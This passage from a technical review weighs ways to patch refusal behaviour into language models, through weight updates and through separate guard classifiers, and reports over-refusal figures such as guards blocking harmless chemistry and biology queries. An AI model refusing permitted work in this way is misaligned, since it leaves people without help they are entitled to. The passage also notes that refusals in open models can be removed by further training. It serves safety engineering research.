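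The likely reason is that full training changes the model far more than is needed to teach refusal. In most layers of the largest model, the change had a stable rank (roughly, the number of directions that carry most of it) of between 40 and 100, yet limiting the change to rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance of safety and reasoning. On the mathematics and science tests, training only 16 middle layers out of 48 worked about as well as training all 48, while training early or late layers did worse.

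Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analysed a simplified linear model. In it, the damage to an old ability is at most about

$$C\,\frac{r-r_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{old}}}$$

where $C$ is the loss of a model without the ability, $r_{\text{new}}$ is the rank that the new task needs and $D_{\text{old}}$ is roughly the number of directions over which the old ability is spread. If the developer sets the rank four higher than necessary, an ability spread over 100 directions suffers at most 4% of the full loss, but one spread over five directions could suffer 80%. LoRA should therefore protect complex abilities better than simple ones. When the researchers gave safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, LoRA no longer offered a good balance between safety and three language-understanding tests. This fits the theory, but the model was also much smaller than the others.

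The paper's title is too strong, since safety training with LoRA lowered some models' reasoning scores in experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues.

Part of the apparent loss of coding ability under full training was over-refusal rather than lost skill. The standard version of the coding tests begins the model's answer with a sentence introducing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence because it made fully trained models write code when they would otherwise often have refused. They didn't test harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about cleaning products, so LoRA might have avoided refusals only on programming problems.

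### Directions that ordinary prompts don't use

With LoRA, training finds its own direction for the change. Null-space methods instead choose the permitted directions in advance, using prompts whose answers should stay the same. The developer runs the old model on these prompts and records the activations that enter a matrix $W$ as the columns of another matrix, $K$. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K=0$, then

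$$(W+\Delta)K=WK+\Delta K=WK$$

The matrix gives the same outputs as before on those prompts, so the next layer receives the same inputs. If every changed matrix meets the condition, the model's answers to the protected prompts stay the same. This holds for updates of any size, whereas the gradient projection in *SAVeR²* removes only the first-order effect of each step.

Suppose each prompt produces just two activations, and a row of two weights turns them into a refusal score. The bleach recipe prompt has activations $(2,0)$, and the patch has to raise its score by 2. The smallest weight change that does this is $(1,0)$. But the patch must also keep the score of an ordinary prompt with activations $(1,1)$ the same, so it can only change the weights along the direction $(1,-1)$.

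| Prompt | Activations | Score change, smallest update $(1,0)$ | Score change, projected update $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach recipe | $(2,0)$ | +2 | +2 |
| Ordinary prompt | $(1,1)$ | +1 | 0 |
| Cleaning-safety question | $(1,-1)$ | +1 | +2 |

The projected update protects the ordinary prompt completely, but it raises the refusal score of the cleaning-safety question twice as much as the smallest update does. If the developer also protects that question, no update direction is left, so the model can't learn the patch.

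*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao et al., 2025) applies the idea to safety training. Its method, NSPO, records activations on 1,000 prompts covering everyday instructions, mathematics and code, then computes the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how strong the activations are in that direction. NSPO treats directions with an eigenvalue below 0.0005 as free and projects every safety gradient onto them during reinforcement learning. The table shows percentages before and after training on about 11,000 safety examples.

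| Test | Llama-3-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful answers | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful answers | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 27.6 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| AlpacaEval (everyday instructions) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

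By comparison, DPO on the safety labels from the same dataset made Llama-3-8B slightly safer on SORRY-Bench, with 14.8% harmful answers, but lowered its GSM8K score to 62.6. In another experiment, reinforcement learning with neither projection nor a KL penalty improved safety but greatly reduced ability. Adding the usual KL penalty preserved ability but lost much of the safety improvement, presumably because it pulled the model back towards its less safe starting point. NSPO avoided both problems even though it moved the weights farther than either alternative, which is more evidence that distance in weight space poorly predicts damage.

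The protected mathematics prompts came from the GSM8K dataset, which makes that result less impressive, but scores on the separate MATH test also barely changed. None of the seven safety tests measured over-refusal, which is a more serious gap. The protected prompts covered general instructions, arithmetic and code, so they probably included few questions about cleaning products, and the two-weight example shows what can happen to prompts the developer leaves out.

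### How exact the protection is

*BetaEdit* and other papers on editing facts suggest that the mathematical guarantee is weaker in practice. With enough varied text, $KK^\top$ usually has no eigenvalue of exactly zero. According to *BetaEdit*, no direction is then completely free, so developers have to treat small eigenvalues as zero. Each edit therefore slightly disturbs the protected knowledge. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that the projection is also estimated from a limited sample of inputs.

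The best-known editor of this kind is *AlphaEdit* (2024), which computes the projection $P$ once and reuses it for every edit. It looks for the update that minimizes

$$\lVert(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta P K_p\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\Delta P\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the inputs for the new facts, $K_1$, produce the desired outputs, $V_1$. The others penalize changes to earlier edits, whose inputs are $K_p$, and large updates. The projection may not be the only reason old knowledge is preserved, since the size penalty or the eigenvalue threshold could also explain it. *FisherEdit* (2026) examines this question.

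*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed most of the original results and then tested longer sequences of edits. After 2,000 edits, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer in 99% of cases, but its score on closely related facts, which the edits should not have changed, fell from 89.5 to 69.0. These related facts are the nearest equivalent in this experiment to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

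Performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits, as the original paper had reported, but after about 5,000, both general ability and refusal behaviour on XSTest got worse. The projection delays the damage from a long sequence of edits but does not prevent it.

### Training only selected weights

A developer can also freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning and train some of the others. Cai and colleagues trained only the attention heads with the least conflict between safety and general ability, which preserved far more ability than training the high-conflict heads. But they computed the conflict scores from the unpatched model, so a developer who applies many patches might have to recompute them as the model changes.

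Sparse memory fine-tuning chooses the weights afresh at every training step. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a table of a million memory slots replaced one MLP layer. Each slot has a key and a value. For every token, the model looks up the slots whose keys match best, 32 in each of four lookups, and combines their values. Training then changes only the values of slots that the new material uses much more than general text does. The score for slot $i$ is

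$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

where $c_i$ is how often the current batch reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches of general text used for comparison, and $n_i$ is how many of those read the slot. With 1,000 comparison batches, a slot that accounts for 4% of current reads but appears in only nine comparison batches scores 0.18. One that accounts for 10% of reads but appears in 999 comparison batches scores 0.0001. The method trains the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest alone.

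Lin and colleagues taught models 1,000 facts one after another. Scores on a different set of factual questions fell by 89% with full training, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well. LoRA's large drop is a reason not to rely on it for long sequences of updates, although storing 1,000 separate facts takes more capacity than learning a refusal. Part of the sparse method's advantage came from using a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), but it still forgot less than the other two when all three used the same one.

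In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this by adding memory layers to an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They first trained the new layers on 50,000 chat responses, then trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions.

| Training | Medical questions, % correct | TriviaQA, % correct | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
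|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| All weights | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

The sparse method raised the medical score by 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full training, but caused almost no forgetting. This only partly replicates the original finding, in which the sparse method learned as much as the others. With the same design, the original rule for choosing slots raised the score by only 0.2 points, so the gain depended on a new rule. The original rule did produce a 2.5-point gain when training could also adjust how strongly the memory affected the model. Because the sparse method learned less, some of its advantage in forgetting might disappear if LoRA training stopped at the same medical score.

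The models in the table kept their original MLP layers and added memory alongside them. Replacing those layers with memory lowered the TriviaQA score by 5 to 8 points and raised the medical score by about 1 point. The same team's earlier version, described in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), also replaced the layers, and the better rule for choosing slots depended on the dataset.

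Nobody seems to have tried the method on refusals. It should keep a bleach patch from affecting poems and programming, because in those tasks the model rarely reads the slots it uses for bleach prompts. But it probably reads many of the same slots when it answers a question about cleaning safety. The developer could add such questions to the comparison text, which would lower the shared slots' scores and steer the patch towards any slots that only the dangerous requests use.

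### Certified regions

A guarantee for all the weights at once would let a developer patch a model without checking afterwards for lost abilities. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region $T$ of weight space in which every model meets a chosen standard:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big]\le\delta\quad\text{for every }\theta'\in T$$

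For example, $\phi$ might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, with $\delta$ set at 20%. The developer can then use any training method to produce a patch. If the new weights fall outside $T$, the developer moves them to the nearest point inside it.

The simplest region gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a model answers when its score, $2w_1+w_2$, is above zero, and its weights are 1 and 0.5. If a patch can move each weight by at most 0.2, the score can't fall below $2\times0.8+0.3=1.9$, so the model still answers after any such patch. For a deep network, the program computes these ranges layer by layer, then searches for the largest region that still meets the standard.

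These ranges become looser with every layer, because the calculation allows for combinations of extreme values that no single set of weights would produce. The limits on early layers may then have to be so tight that those layers hardly change. The experiments reflect this difficulty. For language, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze large models that turn text into numbers and updated only a single layer on top, which classified hate speech or sentiment. The guarantees were useful but conservative, and they covered only one update. The longer experiments, with five tasks in sequence, used small image classifiers, including one in which only the last layer changed after the first task.

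Testing on a sample adds another margin of error. For accuracy, a 95% guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, requires adding $\sqrt{\log(20)/2N}$ to the error rate on $N$ test questions. That margin is 3.9 points for 1,000 questions, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 15,000. A certificate also covers only the kind of question in the test, so one based on school arithmetic doesn't cover questions about cleaning safety.

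### Does safety have its own place in the network?

Choosing which weights to train would be easy if refusal were located in one part of the network. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for such a part by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. Their largest test used 100 harmful prompts that a safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model refused and its counterpart answered. Copying all the MLP weights made the counterpart refuse 61 of the prompts, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. Of the seven four-layer groups of MLP weights, layers 8 to 11 transferred the most refusals. That group was also selected first in all six searches on smaller prompt sets, across two pairs of models.

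These results are limited evidence that refusal behavior is concentrated in one part of the model. MLP layers in this architecture contain roughly seven times as many weights as the attention layers, so their greater effect may largely reflect their size. The best group transferred only 13 refusals on its own, and the others transferred between 4 and 11. The researchers also selected 100 harmless prompts that the safety-trained model wrongly refused, and copying the MLP weights transferred 33 of those refusals. Because of this selection, 33% is not a normal over-refusal rate, but useful and unwanted refusals evidently share many of the same weights. Zong and colleagues did not measure whether the copied weights also affected reasoning or knowledge.

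Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, make a more direct case against the idea that safety has a separate place in a model's weights. They compared the weights of five models before and after alignment and found the directions in which each model's weights had changed most. If these directions were specific to safety, training on harmful answers should affect them differently from training on a useful task. So they trained the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update along the alignment directions.

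The two kinds of update had about the same share of their size in the alignment directions, and that share was no larger than in random directions. But changes along the alignment directions affected behaviour unusually strongly. They improved mathematics more than random changes of the same size, and they also made harmful training more harmful. When the team trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers and then removed these directions, mathematics scores fell along with harmfulness. A model seems to learn efficiently along these directions, whatever it is learning.

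Most of this work was about protecting safety from later training, but the finding also applies to protecting abilities from safety patches. If the directions that change refusal also change mathematical ability, a developer can't protect that ability just by confining a patch to "safety" directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that defences based on such directions face fundamental limits.

The objection applies most strongly, though, to freezing all but the "safety layers", because that method relies on those layers having little other use. LoRA needs only one small change that produces refusals, whether or not the same weights do other jobs. Null-space methods need only enough directions that protected prompts hardly use, so NSPO can work in a network that has no separate place for safety. The two sets of findings are also compatible, since some layers may contribute more to refusal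 than others while also doing much else.

### Running out of room over many patches

The evidence about a single safety update is encouraging, but the evidence about sequences comes from other kinds of training.

| Method | Single updates | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Refusal training on reasoning models | 1,000 facts, with heavy forgetting |
| Null-space projection | Safety training with NSPO | Up to 10,000 factual edits, with decline after about 5,000 |
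| Sparse memory | Medical questions | 1,000 facts, with little forgetting |
| Certified regions | A text classifier's last layer | Five tasks on small image models |

With null-space projection, each patch can use up some of the free directions. Suppose a matrix has 4,096 input directions and ordinary prompts occupy 4,000 of them, leaving 96 free. If preserving the refusals added by each patch takes another four, the free directions run out after 24 patches. Similar patches may share directions, which would make the free ones last longer, but also protecting prompts that resemble those in each patch would use them up faster.

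Niu and colleagues saw the same trade-off within one update. As they increased the protected sample from 500 to 2,000 prompts, general ability improved but safety got worse, which they attribute to the shrinking free space. A developer can enlarge that space by raising the eigenvalue threshold, but this disturbs old abilities more. *BetaEdit* found that the disturbance also kept growing over 2,000 factual edits in null-space editors, and often exceeded that of MEMIT, an editor with no projection. To reduce it, the paper restores a penalty on disturbing old knowledge and recomputes the free directions every 1,000 edits.

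Certified regions have a similar limit. Each new standard adds a region, and the next patch has to stay inside all of them. If arithmetic requires a certain weight to be between 0.8 and 1.2, and the bleach patch requires it to be between 1.1 and 1.5, later patches must keep it between 1.1 and 1.2. The shared region always includes the current weights, so it can't disappear, but it can become too small for another patch.

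A single LoRA patch makes a low-rank change to a weight matrix, but the combined change can have a much higher rank when a developer adds many patches together. Fifty rank-1 patches to the same matrix can produce a change of rank 50, within the range of 40 to 100 that Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured after full training. Each patch may also make the model slightly more likely to refuse an ordinary prompt, and these increases can add up.

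The patches can also interfere with one another, because each was trained without the others. The closest evidence comes from the copied MLP weights. Adding the last of the seven groups of weights reduced transferred refusals from 64 to 61, and in a smaller test on the other pair of models, adding a seventh group reduced them from 8 to 4. These weights all came from one finished model, so separately trained patches might well interfere more.

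O-LoRA reduces this interference by training each new LoRA patch in directions unrelated to the earlier ones. In the calibration experiment by Shihab and colleagues, it prevented most of the accuracy loss but little of the coverage loss. Reusing one small add-on for every patch is no safer, since the trained prefix lost most of its first patch.

The remaining option is to keep the patches separate and use a router, a small classifier that chooses which patches to apply to each prompt. This avoids adding the patches together, but routing errors can accumulate instead. If each of fifty patches wrongly activates on 0.1% of ordinary prompts, and the errors are independent, about 5% of those prompts will trigger at least one patch. A router that can choose only one patch is also poorly suited to a prompt that needs two, such as a request for a poisonous drink written as a plan for an office burglary.

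## Patches that leave the model's weights alone

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and put the patch in a guard, a separate program that reads each request, the model's reply, or both, and blocks the exchange if it looks harmful. For the bleach recipe, the developer might train the guard on more examples, add a sentence to a written policy that the guard reads, or store a rule in a memory that the guard searches.

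### What a fixed model keeps

Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if the guard objects to a request $x$ or an answer $y$, and 0 otherwise. The user receives

$$\text{output}=\begin{cases}y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x) & \text{if } g(x,y)=0\\ \text{a refusal} & \text{if } g(x,y)=1\end{cases}$$

A guard leaves the model's weights $\theta$ unchanged, so adding guards, however many, can't remove any of the model's knowledge or shift its probabilities. Guards can only withhold that knowledge, and switching them off makes it available again. Any answer they let through is one the unpatched model could have given, with the same confidence. A trained prefix also leaves the weights unchanged, but it changes how the model processes every prompt.

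The whole system's calibration can still shift, because the guard changes which questions get answered. In the earlier example of prediction sets with 99% coverage on easy questions and 81% on hard ones, a guard that blocks half of the easy questions lowers overall coverage from 90% to 87%. Refitting the threshold on questions that pass the guard would fix this.

### False alarms across many rules

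The bigger risk is to helpfulness, because false alarms add up across rules just as routing errors do across separate patches. If a guard has 20 rules, and each independently blocks 0.1% of harmless requests by mistake, the total share blocked is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{20}\approx 2\%$$

Over a conversation with ten such requests, the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 18%. Real rules probably overlap in the requests they wrongly block, which lowers that chance. If all 20 rules misfired on exactly the same requests, the combined rate of wrongful blocks would stay at 0.1% per request.

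Testing each rule separately is a poor way to control the total share of harmless requests that are blocked. To keep that total at 0.05% with the 20 independent rules, each rule could block only one harmless request in 40,000. Confirming that rate for a single rule with 95% confidence would take about 120,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

A developer can instead train one classifier for all the rules and set its threshold so that it flags a fixed share of ordinary traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several test classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats. This keeps the false alarm rate from rising as the developer adds rules. But the old and new rules together have to stay within that fixed share, so the classifier may start to miss more harmful requests.

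### Published false-alarm rates

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a "constitution" that defines what is allowed, such as college chemistry homework, and what isn't, such as making the most tightly controlled chemicals. It then trains the classifiers on synthetic examples based on this constitution. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

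| Classifier | Tested on | Harmless requests blocked | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 version | Claude users' conversations | 0.38% | 23.7% |
| 2025 version | MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% | |
| 2025 version | GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% | |
| 2026 version | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% | About 1% |

The 0.38% is an increase over the model's own refusals. It amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it was not statistically significant.

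The 0.05% rate, or one request in 2,000, appears to be the latest that Anthropic has published. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the share of traffic flagged in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a classifier runs on real traffic without acting on the results. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, in which case the false-alarm rate was lower. The guard was strong despite flagging so few requests. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no red-teamer found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

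The improvement came largely from using two stages. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, screens every exchange using almost no extra compute. It sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them. If the probe flags 10% of harmless traffic and the classifier blocks one in 200 of those exchanges, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.05%. Because the probe depends on the model's activations, a later change to the weights could make it unreliable, so developers who combine the two kinds of patch should retest the probe after each weight update.

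The false-alarm rate can also be high in one field even when the average is low. If one request in 500 were a graduate chemistry question, blocking 26% of those would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, but it would make the product much less useful to chemists. *Constitutional Classifiers* attributes the high rate mainly to the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry, since larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms at the same level of protection.

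Anthropic later chose a much stricter setting for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests affected by the safeguards, Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. That is a bigger drop than DirectRefusal caused on GPQA in any of the three models Huang and colleagues trained, and it happened without any damage to the model.

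This kind of damage is easy to reverse. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic says they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

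Wrongly blocking a request does less harm if the system hands it to another model, as Fable 5 does, than if it refuses. On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the system passed 17.6% of those it diverted to Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder.

### Detectors go out of date

A guard needs patches too, because attackers change their methods. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a detector gets worse, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to tell the two apart, using the first month of data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

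Retraining every week largely solved the problem. With the threshold set to allow 0.1% false alarms, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the one trained only once. Each week's detector, rather than people, labelled the new requests, and the next version trained on those labels. This worked as well as using the true labels, apparently because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the old detector to recognize most of the new ones.

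The method has clear limits. When the first detector trained on a week of data instead of a month, self-labelling caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false-alarm rate, while true labels still caught 99.8%. The self-trained detector also caught only 10% and 14% of the harmful prompts from two automated attacks unlike anything in its data. Retraining a detector apparently has to include old examples, as it does for a language model. The weekly retraining used all the data so far, and when Piet and colleagues kept only the half about which the detector was least certain, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by the detector that had never been retrained.

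Still, the developer can retrain a small detector on all of its training data each week, which is rarely practical for a large language model. That is a strong reason to use a detector for problems that change quickly, even if the developer later trains the same refusals into the model.

### Rules learned from user reports

Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, update a guard without training it. The guard decides whether to allow or refuse an AI agent's next action, such as passing on private information. When users report mistakes, a larger language model turns the reports into broad rules in plain English. One rule holds that sharing public information is fine even for people in confidential jobs. When similar cases require opposite decisions, the system also writes narrow rules. For instance, telling someone that a friend attended a lecture may be acceptable for a public talk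 but not for a fringe event. For each new case, the guard looks up the most similar rules and reads them before deciding.

A broad rule based on one mistaken report could cause many wrong decisions, so the guard ignores it until enough evidence supports it. If $s$ reports support a rule and $c$ contradict it, its confidence is the 5% quantile of a Beta distribution:

$$\text{Conf}=Q_{0.05}\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)\big)$$

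If no reports contradict the rule, this equals $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$, which is 0.22 after one supporting report, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five. The guard uses a rule only if this figure is at least 0.55, so a rule needs five supporting reports if none contradict it and about seven if one does.

Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use on three benchmarks, with 50 or 60 cases a day, and gave the system feedback only on its mistakes. The table shows final F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls as missed violations or false alarms increase.

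| Guard | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Looks up similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without the confidence test | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

The confidence test made almost no difference when every report was right, but it prevented most of the damage from wrong ones. Local rules skip the test, so a wrong report can still reach the guard through them.

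The evidence count is also less strict than it appears. The system processes each day's reports as one batch, and a new rule's initial count includes every report in the batch that calls for the same decision, whatever the report's subject. A rule about lectures could therefore pass the test because of four complaints about something else.

A simulation that reports every mistake also provides better feedback than real use would. People who are refused first-aid advice have a reason to complain, but people who get a poison recipe don't. Real reports would therefore probably push the guard towards allowing more, and a single F1 score would not show which kind of error had increased.

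LiSA rebuilds its rules from all the reports so far instead of appending new rules to a list. Kim and colleagues argue that a growing list would fill with overlapping rules and depend on the order in which the reports arrived. The same reasoning favors starting from a fixed checkpoint over chaining weight updates, but rebuilding the rules takes little compute.

### Guards that read a written policy

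Some guards take the policy as part of their input, so the developer can patch them by editing a sentence. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted safety rules from 17 laws and official guidelines in 13 language settings, and trained a 7-billion-parameter guard, BabelGuard, to judge requests against whatever rules it receives. They left a tenth of the rules out of the first stage of training and added them in a second. The table shows results for these held-out rules on difficult requests, which are either harmful ones in professional-sounding language or harmless ones that mention dangerous things.

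| Guard | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the rules, rule not shown | 56% | 6% |
| Before training on the rules, rule shown | 72% | 4% |
| After training on the rules | 96% | 18% |

Showing the guard an unfamiliar rule improved both figures. F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.75, averaged over plain requests, difficult requests and model responses. After training on the rules, the guard caught most of the remaining harmful requests, but its false alarms on difficult harmless ones more than quadrupled. So the over-refusal that weight patches cause in a language model can also appear in its guard. Training improved both figures on plain requests, so a test using only those would have missed the problem.

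Zhao and colleagues also report that the updated guard scored about the same on old rules as on new ones. That is encouraging, but they don't compare the guard's scores on the old rules before and after the update, so we can't tell whether the update made it worse at applying them.

### A guard can forget too

Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, measured forgetting in a guard directly. Their system stores each policy as a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix $U_p$, in the space where the guard represents conversations. If $z$ is a conversation's representation, scaled to length 1, the evidence that it breaks policy $p$ is

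$$e_p=\lVert U_p^\top z\rVert^2$$

This is 1 if $z$ lies entirely within the policy's directions and 0 if it is unrelated to them. Adding a policy adds another matrix without changing the existing ones. With no labelled examples of the new policies, this method reached 92% of the detection score that the guard achieved when it trained on everything together.

To do better, the developer trains the guard on a few examples of each new policy while replaying examples of old ones. This changes the network that produces both $z$ and every $U_p$, so the guard can get worse at applying old policies. After the guard had learned five sets of policies in turn, its F1 for unsafe responses on the first four sets had fallen by an average of 1.6% from its level just after learning each set. The loss is small, but the sequence was short, and the guard had only one update after learning the fourth set.

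Adding a policy can have side effects even without training. The evidence for each old policy stays the same, but the guard bases its verdict on a summary of the evidence for all policies, so a new policy can change the verdict on an unrelated conversation. To limit the effect of false alarms, Bei and colleagues have a second model rewrite a flagged answer to remove the violation. The system refuses only if the guard still flags the answer after several attempts.

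### Cost and open models

A guard that reads policies and explains its decisions can be slow. On one high-end graphics processor, BabelGuard took an average of 1.5 seconds per request, and a larger policy-reading guard from OpenAI took 13 seconds. A smaller version of BabelGuard took 0.06 seconds, but it answers only "safe" or "unsafe" and can't read policies. A developer could screen requests with the fast guard and send only suspicious ones to the slower guard, a two-step approach that Anthropic uses.

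Guards also work only where the developer controls the service. Pak'nSave could have put one in front of its Meal-bot because it ran the bot. A company that publishes a model's weights can publish a guard with them, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the guard and get the bleach recipe as easily as before. For open models, a refusal has to be in the weights to reach every copy, and even then a user can remove it by further training.
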